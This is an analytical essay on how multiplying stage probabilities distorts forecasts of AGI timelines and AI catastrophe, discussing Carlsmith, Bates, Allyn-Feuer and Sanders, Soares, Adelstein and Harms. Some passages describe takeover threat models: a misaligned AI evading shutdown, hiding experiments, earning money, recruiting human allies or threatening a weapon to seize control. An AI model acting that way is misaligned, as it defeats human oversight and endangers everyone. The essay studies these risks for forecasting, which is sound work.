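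This is a good argument for looking at the distribution, but it doesn't support a lower estimate for someone who can't find out whether Smith wired a given house. If Smith wired 18% of the houses, about 10% of all houses burn each year. The median risk is 1% and the geometric mean of odds is about 2%, so an insurer that based its prices on either would lose money.

### Were the answers independent?

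Picking the answer for each stage from a randomly chosen person removes any correlation between the stages. Suppose one person gives 10% to all six stages and another gives 99% to all six. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks each stage's answer at random from the two, the mean product falls to 2.6%.

Bates called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and gave the example that if the first AGI is a simulation of a human brain, that could affect both when AGI arrives and how easy it is to align. Sandberg and colleagues also treated their factors as uncorrelated, though they found that two astronomical sources of correlation had only modest effects.

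A commenter proposed testing how much this matters by multiplying each respondent's own six answers together and comparing the products with the simulation's results.

| Average used | Answers mixed between people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |

The arithmetic mean was slightly above Beckstead's 15% when each respondent's answers were kept together, and mixing answers across respondents cut it almost in half. Bates accepted that correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%, but didn't consider this a fatal error when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. Bates also noted that most correlations between stages were weak, and that merging some stages hardly changed the 1.6% estimate.

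However, the low answers seem to cluster among a few respondents. Three respondents each gave three or more probabilities below 10%. If the 19 such answers in the survey had been scattered at random, we would expect fewer than one person to have that many.

Whether to keep the correlation depends on its source. If some people are gloomy about everything, mixing their answers with other people's could remove a bias. But if the correlation comes from a belief that is relevant to several stages, such as an expectation of sudden jumps in AI capabilities, mixing the answers discards real information. It also misapplies the chain rule, because each person's later answers are conditional on the earlier stages as that person imagined them.

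### Disagreement between people and one person's uncertainty

The simulation treats the spread of answers across 42 people as though it were one person's uncertainty, but the two can be very different. One commenter imagined two respondents who both give a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. The second thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, with survival almost certain in one case and almost impossible in the other. Only the second respondent's view includes the low-risk and high-risk worlds that Bates describes. The survey asked only for single numbers, so it records the same answer for both respondents and can't show how likely we are to live in a low-risk world.

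Disagreement also tends to be between groups with different general outlooks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptics gave a median estimate of 0.10% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while concerned participants gave a median of 25%. The arithmetic mean is about 12.6%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%. Someone who thinks each group has an even chance of being right should say 12.6%, even though 1.8% looks like a compromise.

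Bates's survey offers a simpler way to combine forecasts. Bates also asked respondents for their overall probability of catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds was 23.2% for these direct estimates and 2.3% for the products of the same respondents' six answers, so the direct estimates were about ten times as high. We would expect this gap if Soares's objection to multiplying stages is right, though some respondents also found the questions ambiguous.

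Another commenter made that objection explicitly, adding that a careful forecaster might avoid the multiple-stage fallacy but many people in a survey will not. The commenter expected a survey built on a disjunctive model to produce a much higher risk estimate, and thought it would be just as misleading. Bates answered that Carlsmith's was the only published model with enough numbers to use, and that people who think catastrophe could happen in many independent ways should publish their own models.

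A few extreme answers also had a large effect on the result. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates removed the most extreme 10% of answers for each stage, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates hadn't considered this check before and called it an important limitation. Two checks in the original essay also weaken the claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. When Bates used only the self-described experts' answers, or used adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35–40% of the runs fell below 3%.

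## Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043: the 0.4% estimate

The Open Philanthropy contest in which Bates won a prize also asked how likely artificial general intelligence is by 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics and several prizes from forecasting competitions. They divided the path to transformative AGI into ten steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results.

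### The definition and the ten steps

The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems in use on a large scale by 2043, and set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including running the AI, a share of its training and a robot body where the job needs one. They call such a system "transformative AGI".

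This definition is much stricter than the usual one, which is AI that brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution. It would exclude an AI as intelligent as people that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers, if that AI cost too much to run widely. It would also exclude AI that could do half of all valuable work.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
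| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.7% |
| Warnings or actions by AI systems don't delay it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't delay it | 70% | 0.5% |
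| Pandemics don't delay it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't delay it | 95% | 0.4% |

For the first step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed to jobs that experts had expected to be automated sooner. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but six years later there was a worldwide shortage of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also graded 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars, 27 as too optimistic and four as undecided.

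The second step is finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do. People take 20 or 30 years to learn skilled work, and each attempt builds on the last. A robot cook that refines its technique after every soufflé can't bake a hundred in succession any faster than a person can. An AI that learned only this way wouldn't be ready by 2043 even if researchers invented it well before then. Developers would have to replace most of the practice with simulations, recordings of human work, or many machines that share what they learn.

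The fourth step concerns robots. A $200,000 robot that lasted 20,000 hours would cost $10 an hour. If AI did a tenth of the world's work, factories might have to make about 40 million such robots a year.

### How brain estimates and chip prices led to 16%

The calculation behind the lowest of the ten figures, 16% for running costs, starts with the human brain's computing speed. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOPS, the number of basic arithmetic operations per second. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated that the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOPS. She counted one operation each time a synapse fires, and the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses that each fire about once a second.

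Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this estimate was far too low. They raised it about a thousandfold because in one study it took around 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. They raised it another hundredfold because a neuron can fire up to 100 times a second and computes continuously whether to fire. The result was 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS, at the top of the range in Carlsmith's earlier report on the brain.

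The H100, Nvidia's newest AI chip in 2023, delivered about 10¹⁵ useful FLOPS, and the 0.4% estimate assumed it would cost $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching the brain would therefore cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so costs had to fall roughly 100,000-fold.

Better chips could supply only a small part of that. Computation per dollar had been rising by about 27% a year, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders projected a 38-fold gain over 15 years, leaving five years for manufacturing. Electricity was a harder limit. With 2023 chips, 100 million AIs that each matched the brain would need power on the scale of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. They were therefore at least 99% sure that if AGI at human cost arrived by 2043, it would use far less computation than they attributed to the brain.

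How much less, nobody knew. They spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less to 10²⁵ or more, and combined these with a forecast of chip prices:

| Computation needed | Chance | Chip improvement needed | Chance of that improvement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less | 10% | 10-fold | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100-fold | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.8% |
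| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | Over 10,000-fold | Counted as 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%. Almost two thirds of this comes from the first row, where the 10% is a guess. The total is also sensitive to the cut-off. At 10¹⁷ FLOPS, a tenfold improvement in chips brings the cost to exactly $25 an hour, which narrowly fails. If every combination that comes to exactly $25 counted as a success, the total would be about 26%. Excluding them is defensible, since the $25 also has to cover training and robots, but the estimate shouldn't depend so much on a choice about rounding.

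In the online discussion of the essay, Sanders said he could fairly easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate a little. He calculated that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the probability of this step by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### Which steps matter most

Making a step certain is the same as removing it from the list:

| Steps removed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
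| Robots | 0.7% |
| All five delays | 1.1% |
| Running costs | 2.5% |
| Running costs and robots | 4.2% |
| Running costs and all five delays | 6.6% |
| Running costs, robots, and chip and power production | 9.0% |

No single step accounts for the low estimate. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of 58%, close to the 50% that Soares expects of people who try to look moderate. An overall forecast of 10% would need an average of 79% per step, and a forecast of 50% would need 93%.

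The last row of the table comes from a commenter's objection to the definition. The contest's organisers mainly wanted to know about existential threats, and a superhuman AI could be dangerous even if it were expensive and had no robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that a system's cost doesn't matter if it needs to do only one catastrophic thing. They still concluded that the fundamental problems of alignment would not become pressing within twenty years. That doesn't follow from a forecast about labour at $25 an hour, especially as they thought AGI too expensive to be transformative might well exist by 2043.

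### The authors' defence

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. They said such a calculation can go wrong by overlooking alternative routes or by failing to condition each step on the earlier ones, and they denied making either mistake. They suggested that Silver had made the second when he estimated Trump's chances.

They said they had chosen general steps that don't depend on a particular kind of algorithm. Their one firm technical commitment was that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. Assuming that AGI was on its way had led them to raise their estimate for chip production substantially, and also to raise their estimates of the risks of war and regulation.

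The forecasters' treatment of chips and power is a good example of conditioning. Considered separately, chip production had a 51% chance of growing enough and power generation had a 57% chance, which multiply to 29%. But both depend on how much computation AGI needs, so the forecasters estimated the chance of getting enough of both at each of seven levels of need and averaged the results. Accounting for this common cause raised the estimate by more than half, to 46%.

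They also applied the list to 2100 to show that the method can produce a high number. They got 41%, but only because they dropped the learning step and gave seven of the other nine steps a probability of at least 90%. The 2100 result doesn't support the much lower figures they chose for 2043.

They also argued that 0.4% is less extreme than it sounds. They described 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests a neutral starting point of 2 in 22, or 9%. They conceded that someone who listed 20 successes and two failures could start from 91%. Support theory predicts that such lists will sway people, and neither list gives a reason to treat its entries as equally likely.

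Finally, they looked at what investors believed in May 2023. People who expected AGI to bring either great wealth or disaster would have less reason to save, which would push interest rates up, but long-term real rates were only about 1.6%. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at about $4 billion, while by the authors' arithmetic, a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of AGI's value for ten years would have been worth $10 trillion. They considered the public markets only weak evidence, because investors there had failed to foresee the effects of computers and the internet.

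### Strength in one step can offset weakness in another

The first long reply came from Paul Christiano, who had argued in the debate over Carlsmith's report that forecasters should estimate common causes directly. His main objection was that most of the steps aren't separate requirements. More efficient algorithms need fewer chips. A very capable AI could do physical work with today's robot bodies, while a weaker one would need better bodies. A forecaster who asks whether each factor meets its own threshold leaves out every future in which one falls short and another makes up for it.

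Christiano compared the method to a mistake about the sum of five independent, normally distributed quantities. The sum has a 50% chance of exceeding its average, but someone who requires all five quantities to exceed their own averages will estimate that chance at 1 in 32, or about 3%.

To make the same comparison with the essay's figures for the five technical steps, we can treat each step as an independent normal variable with a standard deviation of 1, and set its bar so that the chance of clearing it matches the estimate. The chance of clearing all five bars is still 1.1%, but the chance that the sum of the variables exceeds the sum of the bars is about 35%. The second figure is an extreme case because it lets a surplus on any step cover a shortfall on any other, and more electricity can't replace a missing algorithm. The 1.1% figure is the opposite extreme, since it lets no surplus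 cover any shortfall.

Sanders replied that he and his coauthor had not made this mistake, because they had multiplied conditional probabilities and their unconditional ones were far lower. Christiano answered, correctly, that conditioning doesn't help here. In his example, each conditional probability is exactly 50%, and multiplying them gives the chance that all five quantities are above average, but the outcome doesn't require all five to be. Treating unnecessary steps as required is the second error in the multiple-stage fallacy, and Sanders's reply addressed only the first, failing to condition.

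Christiano withdrew part of his criticism when he saw that the 16% step lets cheaper chips make up for higher computing needs, and the reverse. He was then unsure what the earlier 60% for algorithms measured. Sanders explained that it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. But the third step also depends on whether the amount of computation is affordable, so the two steps overlap, and a doubt about inefficient algorithms could easily lower both.

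The brain comparison also fits badly with what computers could already do. Christiano suggested that driving might use about a tenth of the brain's capacity, or at least 10¹⁹ FLOPS on the essay's estimate. He thought existing self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴, or 100,000 times less. Sanders called this an excellent argument and said perhaps they should revise their view, though he was reluctant. The cars still learned far more slowly than people and struggled with unmapped routes, unusual signs and heavy snow, and he thought learning faster and handling such conditions might need much more computation. Even so, if similar gaps are common, the lowest estimates of the computation needed should each get a probability above 10%.

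### Delays and lucky breaks

The last five steps together have a 38% chance of success. Christiano pointed out that a war over Taiwan would not make AGI impossible, so the war step's 70% is an adjustment for something that could slow progress. Sanders agreed that the earlier steps assume nothing unusual happens, and said disruptions were easier to forecast separately. But the list has no steps for unusual events that could speed up progress.

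Another commenter added three scenarios: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by a superintelligent but expensive AI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world on course for transformative AGI raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders replied that the paper had not explicitly assigned probability to such scenarios and that doing so was "very reasonable".

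The 14% depends heavily on those three guesses. If the world would otherwise miss the deadline by decades, a boom that saves five years won't be enough, and 5% may be much too high. If each guess is 1% instead, the forecast is still about 3%, and nearly all of that comes from events the ten steps leave out.

The war estimate also fails to condition properly on the earlier steps. This is the first error in the fallacy, which the essay had denied committing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, so the chance of war causing such a delay was 30%. Most of the risk came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, made nearly all advanced AI chips. But the estimate should assume that chip production has already grown enormously, and many of the new factories could be elsewhere.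 When a commenter raised this, Sanders said that they had perhaps relied too much on the present distribution of factories.

### The steps in late 2026

Three and a half years later, the probabilities for algorithms, learning and running costs look too low. The reasoning about regulation still looks sound. It is too early to judge the probabilities for robots, for chips and power, and for war and other disasters.

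In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had little ability to plan or reflect, and they didn't expect its successors to reach AGI without new breakthroughs. By November 2026, METR had found that public models could complete about half of some software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. A system can't do this without following a plan and correcting its own mistakes. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Their forecast could be years too early and 60% by 2043 would still look low, although doing nearly all human jobs is a harder test than doing research.

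Learning speed depends on the kind of work. The models that do these software tasks did not need 20 years of practice, so the bottleneck behind the 40% has turned out to be much weaker for computer work than the essay suggested. Sanders's own example of a difficult case was a swimming instructor, who can't learn by trial and error on millions of children. Success in software doesn't answer that objection. Christiano's indirect reply was that an AI that first becomes excellent at research could help find better ways of learning everything else.

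Running costs provide a check on the brain estimate. Even with chips ten times as good as the H100, a system that needed 10²⁰ FLOPS would cost $25,000 an hour, and no company would use it for routine programming. Since companies already use AI for programming, that work must need far less computation. The remaining human jobs might need more. But if the evidence ruled out everything above 10¹⁸ FLOPS and left the three lowest levels equally likely, the probability of this step, based on the essay's table, would be 51% instead of 16%.

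Sanders and Christiano agreed in 2023 that their deepest disagreement was about how much AI would accelerate its own development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a gradual process, because steam engines, electricity and computers had all helped improve themselves without causing a sudden take-off. They argued that even AI as clever and cheap as people might not speed up technology much, since companies could already hire additional clever people and chose not to. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress is evidence against their view. But the estimate concerns AI research, and factories and power stations still take years to build.

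That is one reason why the robot step remains open. Sanders argued in the discussion that many people would gladly operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet few companies employ them to do so, which suggests that the robots' bodies are inadequate even when a human controls them. A boom in remote-controlled robots would therefore suggest that this step is close to success, regardless of progress in AI.

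The 46% estimate for chips and power depends on growth continuing until about 2038. One part of the estimate looks too pessimistic regardless of recent events. By the essay's figures, running AGI for a tenth of the world's work at under $25 an hour would take at most about 30 million wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Yet three of its seven equally likely scenarios require 100 million or more, which makes sense only if training needs are in the upper part of a very wide range. The other four scenarios average a probability of 79%.

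Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that pressure to slow AI down would grow as AI became more capable. Anthropic's recent delay to its next model fits that expectation, but a six-week pause hardly matters when the deadline is sixteen years away. A 30% chance that regulation causes a decisive delay still seems reasonable, though it could be too low if governments impose long restrictions.

Wars, pandemics and depressions matter less if AGI comes soon, because there is less time for them to happen and more time to recover. The essay advises readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of these risks substantially. If the 38% chance of avoiding all five kinds of delay reflected a constant yearly risk over twenty years, the chance would be 61% over ten years and 78% over five.

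If a reader in late 2026 gives the first three steps 90%, 80% and 50% and leaves the other seven unchanged, the estimate rises from 0.4% to 3.7%. Also using 79% for chips and power and 61% for avoiding delays raises it to about 10%, the bottom of the judges' original range. To go much higher, the reader would have to be more confident about robots and running costs, or allow the steps to compensate for one another.

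Sanders roughly guessed 3% for 2053 and described how earlier progress in self-driving taxis would affect his forecast. If the taxis were common across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere, he would keep his view. If they could quickly learn the signs and rules of new places and were spreading to every country, he would raise his forecast for AGI considerably. If they still struggled in crowded car parks, he would lower it.

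## Near-certain ruin against a 2.6% risk

Nate Soares thought that Carlsmith's six premises had led to far too low an estimate of the risk from AI. His own argument also requires many things to happen together, but for humanity to survive, so he was stacking defeaters against survival. Writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, later stacked defeaters against catastrophe, listing five ways humanity could avoid it, and arrived at a risk of 2.6%.

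### Soares's requirements for survival

Soares wrote that survival is a narrow target, and listed about fifteen requirements for it. He was answering people who thought he saw ruin as the narrow target, one that humanity would somehow hit. Some of the requirements concern the state of the world, such as a leading organisation knowing of a way to use an early AGI to prevent disaster and having enough time to build and align the system. Others concern research, where people have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest concern the organisation itself, whose managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and whose staff must not leak the technology.

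Soares called this a toy model and gave no probabilities for the separate items. He also raised the objection that someone who warns about the multiple-stage fallacy shouldn't commit it in reverse. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, because people who can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. The chance of survival is therefore greater than the product of the separate chances. However long the list gets, he wrote, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

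Suppose humanity must meet fifteen requirements to survive, and there is a 10% chance that it will handle AI competently. If it does, it has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance of meeting each one. The chance of survival is then 4.6%, nearly all of it from the competent case. Each requirement has an overall probability of 54.5%, and multiplying fifteen of those together gives only about 0.01%, roughly one four-hundredth of the correct figure.

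The example also shows that Soares set his floor slightly too high. Even a competent humanity meets all fifteen requirements only 46% of the time, and it would meet thirty only 21% of the time. The floor is exact only if competence guarantees success at everything on the list. But his main point is right, so a reader who wants to check the 90% will learn much more from examining the 10% than from counting requirements.

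Soares's evidence about competence came mostly from the coronavirus pandemic, when the American government blocked private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. The same government paid for vaccines that were ready within a year, so competence can vary widely from one part of a crisis to another. This weakens his argument by making success at any single requirement more likely than his examples suggest, but it also supports his argument by making the requirements less correlated, so success at one is a weaker sign of success at the rest.

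A bigger problem with the list is that humanity may not need everything on it, an objection Carlsmith had raised to Soares's three conditions for survival. Soares noted that very good technical solutions could make up for poor coordination, and that humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by simulating human brains before it builds AGI. He thought these possibilities were too unlikely to bring the probability of ruin below 90%. A commenter called titotal pointed out a larger gap in the argument, which assumes that an early misaligned AI would almost certainly defeat humanity but never lists this as a premise.

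Rob Bensinger replied that human scientific ability is feeble compared with what is possible. He cited the board game Go, where 72 hours of self-play took an AI system past 2,500 years of human study. This supports giving the premise a high probability, but Go has fixed rules, and winning at it requires no factories or allies. Someone who gives the premise only 80% has to put the probability of ruin from misaligned AI at 80% or less.

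*Success without dignity* disputes the requirements more broadly, arguing that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the communities and research fields working on the problem hardly grow in size or influence. If so, several of Soares's requirements would help humanity survive but wouldn't be necessary.

### Twenty-four safeguards at 95% each

The LessWrong dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses Soares's kind of objection against pessimists. A character called Doomimir argues that people can correct a weak AI but not one stronger than they are, because perhaps two dozen things change between the two situations and nobody gets two dozen fixes right at the first attempt.

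Simplicia, the other character, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true chance of success is 90%, and someone splits success into 24 conditions. If they give each condition a generous-looking 95% and treat the conditions as independent, they get only 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give each condition 99.6%, which most people would hesitate to do. Doomimir calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it.

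Simplicia compares the argument with a proof that image generators can't work because they would have to learn hands, birds and colour combinations all at once. Image generators do work, Simplicia argues, because those problems aren't independent. A commenter objected that developers didn't get everything right at once. Early systems produced terrible pictures, and developers could keep trying because a bad picture hurts nobody. The comparison therefore supports Simplicia's point about independence but doesn't address Doomimir's worry about having only one attempt.

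Another commenter suggested judging whether the conditions would all hold by looking at a team's record with earlier problems. A team that has fixed each problem only after it happened will probably be late for the next one too, while a team that has anticipated every minor problem so far deserves more trust with a major one. This record is a better guide than either 95% or 99.6% because people can look it up.

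Pessimists can exaggerate in the same way by listing many routes to disaster. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one occurs. If the right figure is 1%, the chance is 18%. Few people can clearly distinguish a 5% chance from a 1% chance of an unprecedented event. Often a writer gives no figure and says only that the case for disaster is disjunctive, which leaves readers without a number to challenge.

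### Chains built on imprecise concepts

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (January 2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere complained of social pressure to treat Soares's criticism of Carlsmith as settled. When splitting a risk into stages produces a low estimate, the estimate may be low because the method is biased or because the risk really does require several things to happen. Sempere thought a forecaster should give some probability to each explanation, and leaned towards the second.

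Sempere also distrusted the concepts. Many of the arguments he had absorbed seemed to describe theoretical machines quite unlike the neural networks that companies were building, and he couldn't tell which of the old concerns still applied. In his example from economics, a tax on the value of land seems to distort nobody's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. Every step of that argument looks sound, but somebody has to measure the land's value, and the measurement may introduce inefficiency.

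This is an undercutting defeater for a whole chain, and adjusting the individual probabilities doesn't address it. Sempere suggested asking separately whether the model is roughly correct, and what the risk would be if it isn't. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 60% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 10% if it isn't, about Sempere's own figure. If the model gives 90%, the reader's estimate comes to 58%, about a third lower. If it gives 2.6%, the estimate comes to 5.6%, more than double.

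A member of Sempere's forecasting group argued that people who find the idea of AI catastrophe absurd rarely spend years writing about it, so the arguments for the risk will look more numerous and better developed even if they are wrong. A long list of ways to fail may partly reflect who has had the time and motivation to write one.

### Adelstein's five ways to avoid catastrophe

Adelstein gave his estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Each probability in his estimate assumes that the earlier ways of avoiding catastrophe have failed.

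| How humanity avoids catastrophe | Chance that this works | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| The AI gives itself away and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

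By "ordinary training" he meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. He separately put the chance of people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 8%.

Adelstein called it insane to run a 2.6% risk of catastrophe, and thought the world should do far more to reduce it. But he rejected the view that catastrophe was nearly certain, and pointed out that even if each of five stages had a 90% chance of going wrong, catastrophe would follow only 59% of the time.

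He also knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he had avoided it by explicitly assuming that the earlier stages failed. He argued that his list differed from Silver's because a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the others, while a misaligned AI that had given no warning might still be unable to kill everyone.

Most of his optimism comes from the two alignment stages. If alignment were certain to fail at both, the other three probabilities would give a risk of 29%. If people also had no chance of shutting the AI down after a near miss, the risk would be 72%.

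### Harms on conditioning and double counting

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long reply in 2026. He agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but argued that deciding to condition on earlier stages does not guarantee doing it well.

Harms first challenged Adelstein's remark that someone who takes "the outside view" on each step will find considerable uncertainty. Taking the outside view means estimating from general experience with similar cases instead of the details of this one. Harms imagined someone who splits the next century into a hundred stages, one for each year that humanity must survive superintelligence. This person knows nothing special about 2093, so a 99% chance of surviving that year seems reasonable. Multiplying a hundred such guesses together implies a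 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

The guess for 2093 doesn't account for the evidence that surviving until then would provide. If superintelligence is equally likely to be permanently safe or to carry a 2% risk every year, the risk in the first year, 2026, is 1%. After 67 years of survival, the dangerous case is much less likely, so the risk for 2093 is only 0.4%. The total over the century is 43%, compared with 63% if the risk stayed at 1% a year. Harms is right that a general impression can't replace this kind of calculation, but his example doesn't show that any of Adelstein's five figures is wrong.

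His criticism of the third stage does identify a specific error. Adelstein's reasons to expect better alignment methods included steering an AI through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, but by that stage the forecaster should already be assuming that this sort of training has failed. Harms suggested merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This leaves the product unchanged but makes the claim easier to judge, and some readers who accept two separate 70% estimates would balk at 91%.

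Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, ordinary training and later research each have a 95% chance of working. If it is hard, each has a 32.5% chance. Overall, each has a 70% chance of working, the figure Adelstein gave. But if ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is easy falls from 60% to 10%, and the chance that research succeeds falls from 70% to 39%. With his other figures unchanged, the risk of catastrophe rises from 2.6% to 5.3%.

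A commenter on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, thought that Adelstein had used "RLHF" loosely to mean all the methods that companies now use. Harms accepted that he should have checked, and added a note that much of his criticism of RLHF might fail. But this broader reading makes the double counting worse, because if the second stage already covers every current method, the third can rely only on methods that nobody has developed yet.

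Harms also split the shutdown stage into five steps. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, act together, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He then quoted Adelstein's own arithmetic in response: five steps at 80% each give only 33%, not 60%.

This is a fair joke but a weak argument, because Harms also divides an event into steps and gives each a middling probability, which is what he accuses Adelstein of doing. The steps are strongly related, since an attack frightening enough to unite governments would be hard to miss. Adelstein's 60% requires an average of 90% per step, which is not obviously absurd. A better objection is that governments might react to an AI disaster by closing private projects and racing to build their own. Harms considered this more likely than a lasting ban.

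Conditioning on the earlier stages again supports Harms on the final stage. Adelstein suggested that an AI might be unable to run the necessary experiments in secret. But this stage assumes that earlier warnings, if any, did not lead to a shutdown, so the AI may not need to hide. It could also earn money, find human allies and use robots.

If we accept 39% for research and 33% for a shutdown, Adelstein's estimate rises from 2.6% to 8.9%. If we also assume that the AI would certainly be able to win, it rises to 11%. These are large changes, and Harms was right to press for them, but they leave the risk much closer to Adelstein's original 2.6% than to 90%.

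### Objections that apply to both lists

Harms complained that Adelstein had left out other routes to disaster. One powerful AI might seize control even if most others are aligned, perhaps by threatening to release a weapon that could kill all life. People might also lose power gradually, giving up more and more to keep up as AI systems outcompete them. Harms distrusted any claim to have listed every way humans could fail to stay in charge. Misuse is a less convincing example of an omission, because Adelstein had given it a separate and higher probability.

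Soares's list has the same fault in the opposite direction. It leaves out ways humanity might survive without solving all the problems, such as a misaligned AI that can't defeat its opponents, or people responding to a frightening accident better than he expects. In both cases the omissions favour the author's conclusion. Omissions matter more when the product is already small. An extra route to ruin with a probability of 3% would more than double Adelstein's 2.6%, and an equally likely extra route to survival would add substantially to the few per cent that Soares leaves for it.

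Human competence is the main driver in Soares's argument, and Adelstein's list depends on it too. Harms noted that companies in a race might not adopt alignment methods that slow them down. Such companies would probably also play down a near miss, so the third and fourth stages could easily fail together. One correlation does help Adelstein's case, because if alignment methods fail badly and in public, the AI is more likely to give itself away while people can still stop it.

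The objection about middling numbers applies mainly to Adelstein, because Soares never puts numbers on his requirements. He therefore can't be accused of multiplying badly, but nobody can check how his list leads to 90% either. The figure rests on a broad judgement about humanity, which the fifteen items illustrate more than they support.

### Is 2.6% a confident forecast?

Adelstein had accused Yudkowsky and Soares of overconfidence. Harms replied that Adelstein was more confident that things would be fine than the average expert, and arguably more confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. A reader objected in the comments that the median estimate in a large 2024 survey of AI experts was 5%, not far from Adelstein's 2.6%. The reader took confidence to mean how sure people are of their own estimates, and said Adelstein had been open about his uncertainty while Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to have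 almost none.

Harms answered that he meant degree of certainty. Someone who gives a 2.6% risk is 97.4% sure of avoiding catastrophe and has about half as much doubt as someone who gives 5%.

Another commenter proposed a third meaning, based on how far a forecast is from where a reasonable person would start. If someone gave an obscure AI blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election, everyone would call that wildly overconfident, even though it is close to 50%. The commenter predicted that Adelstein had used the word this way, and Harms said he would ask Adelstein.

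By the first of these measures, distance from even odds, Adelstein's estimate is bolder than Soares's minimum, because odds of 37 to 1 against catastrophe are more lopsided than odds of 9 to 1 in favour. If boldness is instead measured by distance from a starting point, the answer depends on which starting point is used. Someone who begins at the experts' 5% needs evidence that halves the odds of catastrophe to reach 2.6%, but evidence that multiplies them by 171 to reach 90%. Someone who begins at 50%, because humans have never lived alongside anything much more intelligent than themselves, needs stronger evidence to reach 2.6% than to reach 90%.

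For this reason Harms thought it more useful to compare evidence than final numbers. In his example, one person starts at 80% and another at 0.2%, and after seeing the same evidence they end at 99% and 5%. Both have multiplied their odds by about 25, so they agree about how strong the evidence is. This is a good reason not to accuse someone of misreading the evidence just because of their final number. But people still have to defend their starting points, and a number that people use to decide policy can't be exempt from criticism.

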